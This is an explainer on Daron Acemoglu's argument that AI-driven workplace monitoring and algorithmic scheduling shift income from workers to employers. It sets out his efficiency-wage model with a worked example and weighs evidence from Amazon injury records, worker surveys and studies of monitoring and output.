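# Daron Acemoglu on AI and the monitoring of workers

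## What Acemoglu claims, and the workplaces he points to

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies economic growth, political power and technology. Since 2021 he has argued that employers use artificial intelligence to watch workers more closely, and that this moves income from workers to firms while adding little to what the economy produces. He also argues more broadly that whether new machines raise wages depends on what people design them for and on how much bargaining power workers have.

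Acemoglu told the policy analyst Kathryn Zickuhr (*In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*) that he became interested in economics as a high-school student in Turkey, then under a military dictatorship, because he wanted to know why some countries grew and became democratic while others did not. He won the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's award for an economist under forty, in 2005, and shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson and Simon Johnson in 2024. Johnson, who is also at MIT, co-wrote most of the texts in which Acemoglu makes his argument about monitoring.

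Acemoglu first set out the argument at length, with a formal model, in the 2021 paper "Harms of AI". *Power and Progress*, a lecture by Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) that previewed their book of the same name, placed workplace surveillance in a long history of technology and wages. Chapter 9 of the book (Acemoglu and Johnson 2023) has a section on the subject, "The Modern Panopticon", and most of the examples below come from it. In November 2023, Acemoglu warned a US Senate forum in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* that AI was heading toward automation and surveillance, which would limit wage growth and probably lead to disappointing productivity. He and Johnson have since repeated the warning in essays. They also wrote two policy papers with the MIT labor economist David Autor, in 2023 and 2026, on what AI that helps workers would look like.

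In their notes to the book, Acemoglu and Johnson trace their interpretation of monitoring to a 2002 paper by Acemoglu and Newman, written long before employers could use machine learning to monitor workers.

### The claim and its terms

Monitoring, in this argument, means an employer's collection of data on what workers do, where they are or how fast they work, which the employer then uses to direct, judge or discipline them. A rent is the part of a worker's pay above the least that would make the job worth taking. Suppose someone would accept a warehouse job at $16 an hour and the firm pays $20. The rent is $4. If the firm finds a way to get the same work for $17, then $3 an hour has passed from worker to employer and no extra parcel has left the building. That is rent shifting: moving income from workers to the employer without producing more. (Economists also use "rents" for a firm's profits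 above the normal return on capital, and Acemoglu and Johnson introduce the word that way. The two uses meet where workers manage to bargain for a share of those profits.)

A so-so technology is good enough for firms to adopt but has little effect on productivity. The book's example is the self-checkout kiosk, which replaces cashiers by handing their work to customers but does not make groceries much cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson call this so-so automation. They put monitoring in the wider class of so-so technologies, although monitoring leaves the worker in the job and changes only the terms of the job.

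Acemoglu and Johnson accept some monitoring as an employer's prerogative, since a firm has to make sure that people do their assigned tasks and do not damage or misuse machinery. They object to what happens beyond that point. Employers used to motivate people partly by watching them and partly by building goodwill through high wages and decent conditions. A supervisor might go easy on someone who felt unwell, and the same person might put in extra effort when the firm needed it. A firm that can see everything its workers do has less need of this goodwill. It can cut wages and still get the work done, which is why Acemoglu and Johnson call monitoring a "rent-shifting activity". Acemoglu also told Zickuhr that an employer who knows everything a worker does has the power to choose between building goodwill and paying low wages under a strict regimen.

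The claim that monitoring barely raises output is separate from the claim that workers lose by it, and is harder to establish. Acemoglu and Johnson write that monitoring lets employers get more work out of people, which ought to mean more output per hour, but also that it improves productivity little or not at all. Both can be true if the extra output is small, or if the worker's added effort is counted against it. "The Modern Panopticon" argues for the productivity claim on the grounds that people do not get better at a job because it pays less, and that they may lose motivation. It cites no measurement of output from a monitored workplace.

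### Offices, warehouses and delivery vans

The earliest modern case predates AI. In the early 1980s Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and business scholar, interviewed workers whose employers were bringing in digital systems. One office worker said expense-tracking software had become a way for management to check up on staff, with changes visible "on a minute-by-minute basis if they want to." The remark, from Zuboff's 1988 book, is first-hand testimony about what managers could see, but it doesn't indicate how often they looked or what happened when they did.

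Acemoglu's main example is Amazon. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the company gathers large amounts of data on warehouse and delivery workers and feeds them to algorithms that reorganize the work to increase throughput and reduce disruptions. In warehouses, it tracks how often workers take breaks, how long the breaks last, and whether workers keep up the required effort. Acemoglu and Johnson report that many facilities dismiss a sizable proportion of their workers for falling short, and that some dismissals follow automatically from the data. Amazon disputes that any are automatic. Acemoglu and Johnson also describe such workplaces as dangerous, citing Amazon's injury rates.

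They rely on journalism for all this. Their notes cite a 2019 article by Colin Lecher, which quotes a labor advocate saying that workers feel "treated like robots", and a 2021 *Washington Post* article by Jay Greene, in which a New Jersey employee complained that managers "basically can see everything you do." Greene was writing about how surveillance was encouraging union drives at the company. Witnesses in a labor dispute are not a representative sample of the workforce, even if their accounts are accurate, and the chapter gives no dismissal rate that readers could compare with those at other warehouses.

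Amazon's pay complicates the claim that monitoring lets firms cut wages. Amazon monitors its workers closely, but Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that its minimum wage is higher than that of several other retailers, including Walmart. Acemoglu told Zickuhr that $15 an hour was a good wage for workers without much education, and more than many young high-school graduates could get elsewhere, but that the jobs were still not good ones because of the surveillance and the lack of autonomy. An unpleasant job has to pay more to attract workers, so part of Amazon's higher pay may be compensation for the conditions rather than a rent. The argument depends on what Amazon would have paid if it had monitored its workers less, which the comparison with Walmart cannot show.

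Acemoglu and Johnson discuss delivery work briefly. Amazon requires its delivery employees and contractors to download a tracking app, "Mentor", and keep it running. They write that the app enables closer monitoring and that Amazon has announced further AI tools for the same purpose, but they do not say what the app records or what penalties follow. They also write that FedEx and other carriers use data collected from employees to impose tight schedules, which in their view explains why many drivers are always rushed. Customer demand for fast delivery would also put drivers under time pressure, and they do not separate the two causes.

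Acemoglu and Johnson write only one sentence about office staff, noting that employers now track how people use their time on computers and communication devices. They don't say what employers do with the information. They cite no specific source for this or for what they write about Mentor and FedEx. They seem to treat these practices as common knowledge, which may be reasonable for the fact that tracking exists but less so for claims about its effects.

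### Flexible scheduling

The other practice in the chapter is flexible scheduling, which relies mainly on data about customers. Employers change shifts at short notice to match the demand that software predicts. Acemoglu and Johnson begin with a fast-food worker on an 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. shift. Knowing the hours in advance gives the worker control over the rest of the day. If the manager learns that a crowd will arrive after four, the restaurant gains by keeping the worker on, but three things might prevent this. The first is countervailing power, which comes from unions and other organized groups that can check employers. The second is goodwill and shared norms about what a boss may ask. The third is the technical difficulty of predicting the crowd. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that in American service work the first two barriers had already gone, and that AI and mass data collection removed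 the third.

Companies such as Kronos supply the software, and employers use its forecasts in several scheduling practices. Under a zero-hour contract, the employer does not commit to providing regular paid hours. With real-time scheduling, managers phone workers the night before to call them in early, extend a working day already under way, or cancel a shift at short notice without paying for it. In "clopening", the same employee closes a store late in the evening and opens it early the next morning.

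Acemoglu and Johnson class these practices, like monitoring, as rent shifting through a so-so technology. The firm gains a little revenue by having more people on hand at busy times and fewer at slack ones, while workers lose more, in predictability and sometimes in income. Their general source is *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. They also quote, from a 2019 publication by Ndzi, a British worker on a zero-hour contract who had spent six and a half years in the same role without promotion and whose employer had refused a request for training. The complaint is serious, but it concerns a stalled career and doesn't bear directly on short notice or on how small the employer's gain is.

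Some of these practices are also less closely tied to AI than others. Last-minute changes that track a forecast need something to make the forecast, but a zero-hour contract is a legal arrangement that an employer can write without any software. The example probably supports, at most, the claim that forecasting makes such contracts more useful to a firm.

### Gig platforms

The closest Chapter 9 comes to gig work is the delivery contractors who must run Mentor. The later writing adds one direct example, Amazon Flex. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes it as a phone app through which Amazon hires drivers, monitors them and ends their work, which the company calls "deactivating" them. The paper discusses Flex alongside Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that a start-up built with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities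 in the Pacific Northwest. The assistant reads work orders and prompts cleaners step by step, telling them, for example, which product will lift a grease stain. It then uses computer vision to check that the job meets the contract, and sends the cleaner back if it does not.

That is also monitoring, by any ordinary definition. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker and decline to say the same of Flex. They guess that the technology differs little and locate the difference in intention, since Empowerment Companion is meant to build up the worker's autonomy and Flex is apparently meant to enforce central control. They add that they cannot tell which design works better, or whether employers will find the assistant more profitable once they use it the way Amazon uses Flex. This position is more tentative than the one in the 2023 book. It makes the verdict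 on a monitoring tool depend on how an employer chooses to use it, and that choice can change.

Their argument about ride-hailing differs in that it doesn't involve surveillance. Using US survey data, they calculate that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to about 780,000 in 2018, while the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. They attribute both changes to apps such as Uber and Lyft, which lowered barriers to entry by letting almost anyone with a car and a phone compete with drivers who had learned the streets and held a license. Acemoglu doesn't examine how ride-hailing apps track, rate or steer their drivers, either there or in "The Modern Panopticon," which is surprising because the subject seems to suit him well.

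### The panopticon, the early factories and the railways

Acemoglu and Johnson take their chapter's image from the panopticon, a circular prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1791. Guards at the center could stay out of sight while giving inmates the impression of constant observation. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the design began as a factory. Jeremy's brother Samuel, a naval engineer working in Russia for Prince Grigory Potemkin, wanted a few supervisors to be able to watch as many workers as possible, and Jeremy extended the principle to schools, hospitals and prisons. The British government showed some interest but did not provide enough money, and nobody built the original version. In Acemoglu and Johnson's view, the design clearly appealed to factory owners because surveillance would make people work harder without higher wages to motivate them.

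Acemoglu and Johnson write that British textile manufacturers also didn't rush to build panopticons, but followed the same approach by other means. They broke skilled weaving into simple, repetitive tasks and hired unskilled workers, many of them women and small children, for days of up to fourteen hours, supervising them closely and paying them little. Weavers objected to the discipline as much as to the noise. One said in 1834 that a factory worker faced "a discipline that a hand-loom weaver can never submit to." In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson explain that weavers resented this discipline because many had run their own small businesses from their cottages, buying spun cotton and selling cloth. They also predict there that AI will subject the workers who keep their jobs to "increasingly demeaning forms of surveillance and control."

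The textile mills are imperfect evidence about monitoring because supervision and automation arrived together. Hand weavers' wages fell by more than half, but Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this chiefly to power looms, which needed few workers and left hundreds of thousands of people crowded into a declining trade. The testimony shows that weavers hated the new discipline, but not how much of the fall in their income it caused.

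Acemoglu and Johnson contrast the railways with the textile mills. When the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in September 1830, the going wage in the region was about one pound a week, and they report in chapter 5 that the company paid double. It also provided cottages and smart uniforms. In the 2022 lecture they said the railways chose high wages over the mills' close supervision partly because railway staff were hard to watch, and partly for "efficiency wage" reasons. Employers pay an efficiency wage, which is above the minimum needed to hire, so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking. On this reading, the railway workers' extra pay was a rent, which they received partly because their employer could not easily watch them.

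Chapter 5 itself puts more weight on skill and trust. The first trains had no brakes. To stop, a driver had to work a series of valves in the right order to throw the wheels into reverse, and for a time only one driver in the country could do it in the dark. A driver with that skill would have been well paid however closely he was watched. The monitoring explanation fits the ticket sellers better. Their work required no such rare skill, but they handled considerable sums of cash, and a well-paid clerk had a lot to lose by stealing.

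## Why employers may monitor too much: the economic model

The well-paid railway clerk resembles the worker in Acemoglu's formal model of monitoring. Acemoglu sets out the model in section 3.4 of *Harms of AI* (2021), building on older work about management. In *The labor market and corporate structure* (2002), Acemoglu and Newman wanted to explain why firms in the United States and Canada employed more managers per worker than firms in Japan, Italy, Spain and Norway. They argued that firms monitor workers more closely where wages are low.

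### Paying workers so that they have something to lose

Both papers take the idea of the efficiency wage from Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. If workers who lose a job can immediately find another at the same pay, the threat of dismissal gives them no reason to work hard. Employers who cannot easily see how hard people work therefore pay more than the minimum needed to hire them. When all employers do this, they hire fewer people than want jobs, and the risk of unemployment gives workers a further reason not to shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz took the amount of monitoring as given, but Acemoglu and Newman let the firm choose it.

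In the model, a worker, once hired, either works or shirks. Working takes effort, which the worker dislikes as much as losing an amount of money e. A shirker produces nothing, but the firm is too large to notice one person's missing output. It catches a shirker with probability q(m), where m is the amount of monitoring per worker. More monitoring raises this probability, though each added unit raises it by less than the one before. Monitoring might be done with supervisors, cameras or software, and each unit costs C. The firm pays nothing to a shirker it catches, but it cannot impose a fine.

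Someone who works ends up with the wage minus the effort, w − e. Someone who shirks keeps the wage with probability 1 − q(m), and so can expect (1 − q(m))w. Working is at least as attractive when

w − e ≥ (1 − q(m))w, which simplifies to w ≥ e/q(m).

A firm that faces no competition for workers pays no more than this, so w = e/q(m). It has to pay twice the cost of effort if it catches half of all shirkers, but only about 11 percent more than the cost of effort if it catches nine in ten. Anything above e is the worker's rent, assuming the worker's alternative is worth nothing.

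The firm chooses the level of monitoring, m, that minimizes the combined cost of wages and monitoring, e/q(m) + Cm. At that level, the last unit of monitoring saves as much in wages as it costs.

The wage is a cost to the firm but not to the economy as a whole, because it only passes from owners to workers. Employing someone uses up only the effort, e, and the monitoring, Cm. If the firm monitors slightly less than it would like, it has to raise the wage, and workers receive the whole increase. The firm's total cost hardly changes, because it was already at its minimum, where small changes in monitoring make almost no difference. The money saved on monitoring therefore covers nearly all of the wage increase.

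Acemoglu and Newman prove that a free market never maximizes total surplus, meaning output minus the costs of effort and monitoring. A planner maximizing this surplus would cut monitoring and raise wages until firms made no profit. Acemoglu and Newman therefore call monitoring partly "rent-seeking", the economists' term for spending resources to capture income instead of creating it.

"Too much" has a narrow meaning here, though. Employers spend real resources on winning a larger share, which counts as waste if a dollar is worth the same whoever receives it. But Acemoglu and Newman also show that, given what firms can and cannot observe, no planner could make workers better off without making owners worse off. The planner's remedy, a tax on profits that pays for a wage subsidy, would take money from owners.

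### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu's papers. Let the chance of catching a shirker be q = m/(1 + m), the cost of effort e = 10, and the price of monitoring C = 0.4. The wage is then 10 + 10/m, and the firm's cost per worker is 10 + 10/m + 0.4m, which is lowest at m = 5.

| Case | Monitoring (m) | Chance of catching a shirker | Wage | Spending on monitoring | Firm's cost per worker |
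|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own choice | 5 | 83% | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Slightly less monitoring | 4.5 | 82% | 12.22 | 1.8 | 14.02 |
| Technology caps m at 2 | 2 | 67% | 15 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Monitoring costs 0.1 a unit | 10 | 91% | 11 | 1 | 12 |

Reducing monitoring from m = 5 to m = 4.5 costs the firm about 0.02 per worker and gives the worker about 0.22. The net gain, 0.2, is the saving on monitoring. No firm has a reason to make the change on its own, since it would bear the cost and get none of the gain.

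Acemoglu treats AI as a technology that lifts a limit on monitoring. Suppose that before AI no firm could monitor beyond m = 2, however much it was willing to spend, and so had to pay a wage of 15. AI removes the limit, the firm moves to m = 5, and the wage falls to 12. With employment fixed, the firm gains 1.8 per worker and the worker loses 3. The difference of 1.2 is the firm's additional spending on monitoring, which doesn't raise output because the worker was already working.

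Competition for workers can limit monitoring, as the old technical limit did. If other employers offer jobs that leave people 5 better off after the cost of effort, this firm must pay 15 to hire anyone. At that wage, people have enough to lose that the firm needs no more monitoring than m = 2. A union or a minimum wage that sets pay at 15 has the same effect on monitoring, but it raises the firm's cost per worker from 14 to 15.8, so the firm hires fewer people. Acemoglu and Newman conclude that such wage floors may raise net output, or lower it only a little, even though they reduce employment.

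### What follows from the assumptions

In this model, monitoring cannot raise output per worker. Whatever m the firm chooses, it sets the wage just high enough to stop shirking, so everyone works with the same effort. This is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence that monitoring does little for productivity. The model also leaves out the faster pace of work that Acemoglu and Johnson describe in warehouses. In a workplace where some people do shirk, or where software reveals that a process is badly organized, closer monitoring could increase output.

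Dismissals fit the model poorly too. In the model, the threat of dismissal is enough to stop anyone from shirking, and the firm never mistakes a worker for a shirker, so it never dismisses anyone for slacking. The dismissals reported at Amazon suggest either that the targets are beyond what some people can do or that the measurements are faulty. The model includes neither possibility, because it has only one level of effort and no false alarms.

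The model also leaves out the book's argument about goodwill, since a high wage motivates workers in it only because they fear losing that wage. If monitoring does erode goodwill, the damage is larger than the model allows, because output could fall, but the equations don't support that claim.

Hiring matters more to the result. When the cost of a worker falls from 15.8 to 14, firms will want more workers, and each additional one adds to total surplus. Acemoglu therefore claims that AI monitoring lowers surplus provided the old cap on monitoring was not too low. In the example, each new hire produces something worth between 14 and 15.8 and uses up only 12 in effort and monitoring. If the value of extra workers declines steadily over that range, and the people hired would otherwise have produced nothing, employment would have to grow by about 41 percent to make up for the 1.2 lost on every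 existing worker. That would be a very large response to an 11 percent fall in the cost of labor.

If the old cap was m = 0.5, firms caught only a third of shirkers and had to pay 30. Lifting the cap cuts the cost of a worker by more than half, and an 18 percent rise in employment is enough to increase total surplus. Better monitoring could therefore create enough jobs to outweigh the waste where employers could previously see almost nothing, perhaps with people who work alone on the road. Workers already employed would still lose more than half their pay.

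The conclusion is weaker still if AI makes monitoring cheaper instead of lifting a cap. In the last row of the table C falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The firm doubles its monitoring to m = 10 and the wage drops from 12 to 11, but spending on monitoring falls from 2 to 1. The firm gains 2, the worker loses 1, and total surplus rises by 1 even before any new hiring. If monitoring became free, the waste would disappear altogether, and so would the worker's rent. (The rise in surplus is not guaranteed. With a different relation between monitoring and detection, a lower price could lead the firm to buy so much more that it spent more in total.)

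In the second half of their paper, Acemoglu and Newman treat every supervisor as someone who could have been producing, so monitoring uses up labor. Software that reads data from scanners a warehouse already owns uses up much less. For AI, the prediction that wages fall therefore seems more likely to hold than the prediction that total surplus falls. Wages fall whether AI lifts a limit on monitoring or lowers its price, unless competition or a wage floor keeps pay up.

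Acemoglu admits that systematic evidence is scarce. *Harms of AI* states in its abstract that there is "no conclusive evidence" that the costs it describes, including monitoring, are imminent or substantial. The older paper, by Acemoglu and Newman, doesn't test the model but reports a pattern across countries. Between 1973 and 1995, the ratio of managers to other workers appeared to climb rapidly in the United States and Canada, while it was flat or rose only slightly in Italy, Spain, Japan and Norway. Acemoglu and Newman connect this with a fall of as much as 30 percent in the wages of American unskilled and production workers, because firms needed more supervision to keep people working as pay fell. They warn that countries define managers differently. Managers also do much besides supervise, so the pattern fits the model but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

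### So-so technologies that replace nobody

The other half of the theory comes from Acemoglu's work on automation with Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. A machine that takes over a task affects the demand for workers in two ways. The displacement effect is the loss of the work that people used to do. The productivity effect comes from lower costs. Firms can charge less and sell more, so they hire people for the tasks that machines cannot do, and customers can spend what they save on other things. Whether workers as a group gain depends largely on how much costs fall.

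A store that replaces a cashier costing $20 an hour with a machine costing $5 frees $15 an hour for other uses. If the machine costs $19, an example of so-so automation, the store frees only $1, but the cashier still loses the job. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add to a firm's output. They retell an old joke about a factory of the future that employs a man to feed a dog and the dog to keep the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but the factory has no reason to hire a second man or give the first one a raise.

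Monitoring and flexible scheduling have no direct displacement effect. Acemoglu and Johnson call them so-so because they raise productivity little or not at all, which gives firms little reason to expand and bid up wages. They write, "There is no productivity bandwagon from so-so automation and worker surveillance."

Self-checkout kiosks and monitoring share a label but affect hiring differently. A kiosk reduces the number of cashiers a store wants. In Acemoglu's own model, monitoring lowers the cost of each worker, so firms want to hire more of them. The likely harm from monitoring is therefore lower pay rather than fewer jobs, and the two technologies may need different policies.

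In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms are especially keen to automate jobs that pay rents. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour to someone who could produce $16 worth of output elsewhere, so that $4 of the wage is rent. If a machine can do the job for $18, the firm saves $2 by buying it, but the economy loses $2 because it spends $18 to free labor worth $16. As with monitoring, the firm wants to eliminate the worker's rent because it is a cost to the firm, although for society it is only a transfer.

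Using US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation moved people out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35 percent more than their alternatives, a premium economists call a rent. They estimate that the cost savings would have raised productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that automating high-rent jobs in particular cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain. They don't count extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work as rent, a distinction that makes Amazon's wages hard to interpret.

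These estimates cover machines that replaced people, mostly before modern AI, and don't directly measure the output of monitored workers. But they make it more plausible that a technology can be profitable for firms while adding little to productivity. However, if closer monitoring cut the pay in the example from $20 to $17, the firm would no longer want the $18 machine, and the economy would avoid a wasteful purchase. Acemoglu and Restrepo hold each job's rent fixed, so their estimates leave out this possibility.

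Acemoglu and Johnson see automation and surveillance as products of the same approach to AI, which depends on massive data collection. A company can break a job into narrow tasks, record how people do them, and train an algorithm to take over. Managers can use the same records to check on the remaining workers. Once a firm has paid to collect the records for one purpose, using them for the other costs little. This argument concerns the direction of technology, which the model of monitoring leaves out. In the model, monitoring (m) only helps catch shirkers and has no effect on what machines can do.

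### Other models of AI, management and rents

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) builds a model around that missing link. Its opening example is customer service, where companies have long recorded calls "for quality assurance". AI firms now ask for recordings of the best performers and train chat assistants to copy how they solve problems. Until recently, a company could use such expertise only while it employed the person who had it. Once the company owns a copy, that person has less bargaining power, and workers who foresee this hold back what they know.

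Monitoring pushes output both up and down in this model. Shared expertise makes less skilled colleagues more productive, and this gain is far from "so-so", but it shrinks when workers withhold what they know. Cullen and colleagues find that letting each worker own their data stops the withholding but can leave all workers worse off, because one person's data strengthens the firm's bargaining position against everyone else. Collective ownership gives the best outcome in their model.

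An earlier model is closer to what Acemoglu and Johnson say about the pace of work. In *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality*, Skott and Guy (2005) argue that information technology let firms watch low-skill workers more closely and so reduced those workers' power. Their model is also an efficiency-wage model, but it lets effort vary. Closer monitoring may widen wage inequality and raise both the effort and the unemployment of low-skill workers. Skott and Guy count the rise in effort in the model's favor because people were observed to be working harder, which the usual explanation of inequality, that technology increased the demand for skill, does not account for.

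The two efficiency-wage models can predict opposite effects on employment. Cheaper labor encourages hiring when effort is fixed, but when effort can vary, a firm that gets more out of each worker may need fewer of them. Acemoglu's claim that employers use AI to speed up work seems to require something like Skott and Guy's version, which also allows output per worker to rise. Whether that rise is a gain depends on how much of a burden the extra effort places on workers.

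In *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* (2024), the labor economist Owen Davis looks beyond monitoring to management in general. He reports that in a range of theoretical models, AI tools can let employers capture more of the rents attached to a job. Employers can do this through monitoring, but also through wage bargaining, where software that predicts the lowest offer a job seeker would accept could let a firm pay exactly that. Davis also points to possible benefits. Job recommendations may direct people to better openings, hiring algorithms may be less biased than the humans they assist, and even an automated monitor may be preferable to a capricious boss.

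Davis's criticism of economists applies to much of Acemoglu's own work. In the standard approach, economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and study which ones a machine could do, so they leave out how employers manage the people doing the rest. In their 2026 policy paper, for example, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change. Technology can make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. Monitoring has no category of its own, although Acemoglu had been warning about it for five years.

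Davis says that the concerns raised by these models have some basis in case studies and journalism but have not been tested quantitatively. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Internal Research Fellow Owen Davis*, he calls his own models "toy models" and says he would most like to see a study in which a large company with many offices introduces an AI monitoring tool in some of them at random, and researchers compare pay, turnover, job satisfaction and profits before and after. To test Acemoglu's argument, the study would also need to measure output and effort, because profits could rise through either better work or lower wages.

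## What injury records, surveys and experiments show

The existing evidence tests the parts of Acemoglu's claim separately, unlike the trial that Davis proposes. Injury records and most surveys concern harm to workers, and most experiments concern output. There is much less evidence on pay.

### Injuries at Amazon

Acemoglu and Johnson cite a rate of about six serious injuries per 200,000 hours worked at Amazon in 2020, nearly twice the warehouse average. One hundred full-time employees work roughly 200,000 hours in a year. The Verge gave the figure as 5.9, from analyses by the *Washington Post* and the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions. Both analyses used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or a change of duties to recover.

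Later union figures suggest that the gap has lasted. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) put Amazon's total injury rate at 6.0 per 100 workers in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2020. The center also found that Amazon's rate of serious warehouse injuries in 2024 was still nearly double that of other companies.

Amazon's own figures are more favorable. The company says recordable injuries in its US warehouses, meaning those that need more than basic first aid, became 39 percent less frequent between 2019 and 2025, with a 16 percent fall in the last year. The unions start from 2020 because it was the last full year before Amazon announced a plan to halve its injuries, but the rate had already dropped between 2019 and 2020. The union figure also covers more than warehouses and stops a year earlier.

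Amazon reports an even larger fall, of 79 percent, in warehouse injuries that kept people off work. But that figure excludes injured workers who moved to lighter duties instead of staying home. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, calculated that Amazon had 5.1 such light-duty cases per 100 employees, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry (The Nation, 2024). The reported fall may therefore overstate how much safer the work has become.

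*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) reports an eighteen-month investigation of Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then led by Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff conducted 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon. More than two-thirds of Amazon's warehouses exceeded that average, so a few bad sites cannot account for the gap.

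Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative. It had earlier objected that competitors report their injuries under different codes. If other warehouses record a smaller share of their injuries than Amazon does, the true gap is smaller than the records show. But the Senate investigators suspected that Amazon's on-site first-aid staff delayed outside treatment and so kept some injuries out of the records, which would make the true gap larger.

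Even a perfectly measured gap would not isolate the effect of monitoring. The investigators blamed Amazon's injuries on speed requirements, but also on repetitive movements, badly designed workstations, heat, conveyor belts that kept running when it was unsafe, and packages piled on floors. A warehouse with none of Amazon's tracking could have all of these other hazards. Monitoring matters most for the speed requirements, since a company can't discipline people for missing a rate it doesn't measure. To separate the effect of monitoring from that of the other hazards, researchers would have to compare workplaces with the same tasks and equipment but different tracking or penalties.

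During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed requirements and gave workers more time off. An internal team studied both changes in Project Soteria, which Senate investigators describe as the company's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the team found that both policies lowered injury risk and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Company leaders refused on the grounds that this might "negatively impact" productivity.

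Amazon's Soteria study is better evidence of harm than any comparison with competitors, because the company, the buildings and the tracking stayed largely the same while the penalties changed. It isn't conclusive, because the pandemic changed much else about warehouse work at the time, and a second internal team reviewed the findings and blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty". Washington State's labor regulator also cited Amazon for practices that it said forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge cleared the company.

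The refusal is also evidence about output, where it counts against Acemoglu. If Amazon's leaders were right, disciplining people for slowness increases the number of parcels shipped. A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitions pickers (the workers who fetch items for orders) could perform before risking back injuries. It found that workers regularly exceeded the limit, and Amazon declined to enforce it. The company evidently expected to gain from the faster pace. That expectation doesn't establish how much output rose, but "so-so" seems the wrong word for a practice that yields extra output by injuring workers. The objection to it would be that the harm from the injuries outweighs the value of the extra parcels and falls mostly on workers.

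### What workers report

For *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) designed a nationally representative survey of 1,273 US workers, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in July 2024. About 68 percent reported some form of electronic monitoring at least some of the time. Forty-five percent reported cameras, 37 percent tracking of their productivity, and 27 percent tracking of their location. Among people who regularly used a computer, phone or tablet for work, 52 percent said their employer monitored it. About a third of workers said an automated system set their schedules at least some of the time, though this figure doesn't show how much notice they got.

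Employers report more monitoring than workers do. *Labor as Capital* cites a 2024 survey of firms by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which about 90 percent of US firms said they monitored workers in some way and 72 percent said they monitored the speed of work. These figures include firms that monitor only some of their staff, and workers don't always know about monitoring software running in the background.

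Two patterns in the survey fit Acemoglu's theory poorly. Acemoglu and Newman argued that firms watch workers more closely where wages are low, but Hertel-Fernandez found similar levels of monitoring at all levels of earnings. In their model, a union that raises pay also gives the firm less reason to monitor, but 85 percent of unionized workers in the survey reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of others. Neither pattern refutes the theory, because the survey question does not distinguish a logged-in laptop from a timed bathroom break, and union members may know more about what their employers collect.

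The health results are more favorable to Acemoglu's argument. The survey for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth asked people how often their employer monitored their productivity electronically and, in separate questions, about their pace of work, anxiety and injuries.

| Share of workers reporting | Productivity monitored all the time | Productivity never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
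| Feeling anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| An injury at work in the past year | 9% | 4% |
| An injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

After adjustment for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, the injury rates were 9.6 percent against 5.2 percent. Only about 7 percent of the sample, roughly 90 people, had suffered any injury, so the injury figures are much less certain than those on pace. Hertel-Fernandez says the survey cannot show whether monitoring causes the harm. Employers may be more likely to monitor dangerous, hurried jobs, and controls for industry and occupation remove only part of that difference.

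Hertel-Fernandez also asked people with some monitoring what their employers used it for. Among those who strongly agreed that the purpose was discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The figure was 67 percent among those who strongly agreed that monitoring was used to stop them from raising problems. Monitoring meant to protect health or improve performance was not related to unsafe pace or injuries.

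This supports Acemoglu's later, more tentative view of monitoring tools. It also fits Project Soteria, where injury risk fell when the penalties stopped but the tracking continued. However, each respondent answered both questions, and someone whose manager is always telling them to hurry may conclude that the cameras are there for discipline, whatever the employer's reason for installing them.

### Monitoring and output

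Psychologists and management researchers have often measured how well monitored people perform. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, which pooled the results of earlier studies covering more than 23,000 people, some in laboratory experiments and others at work in call centers, in offices and on police patrol. Ravid found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance. All types of monitoring tended to increase stress, though workers who understood how and why their employer monitored them were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated.

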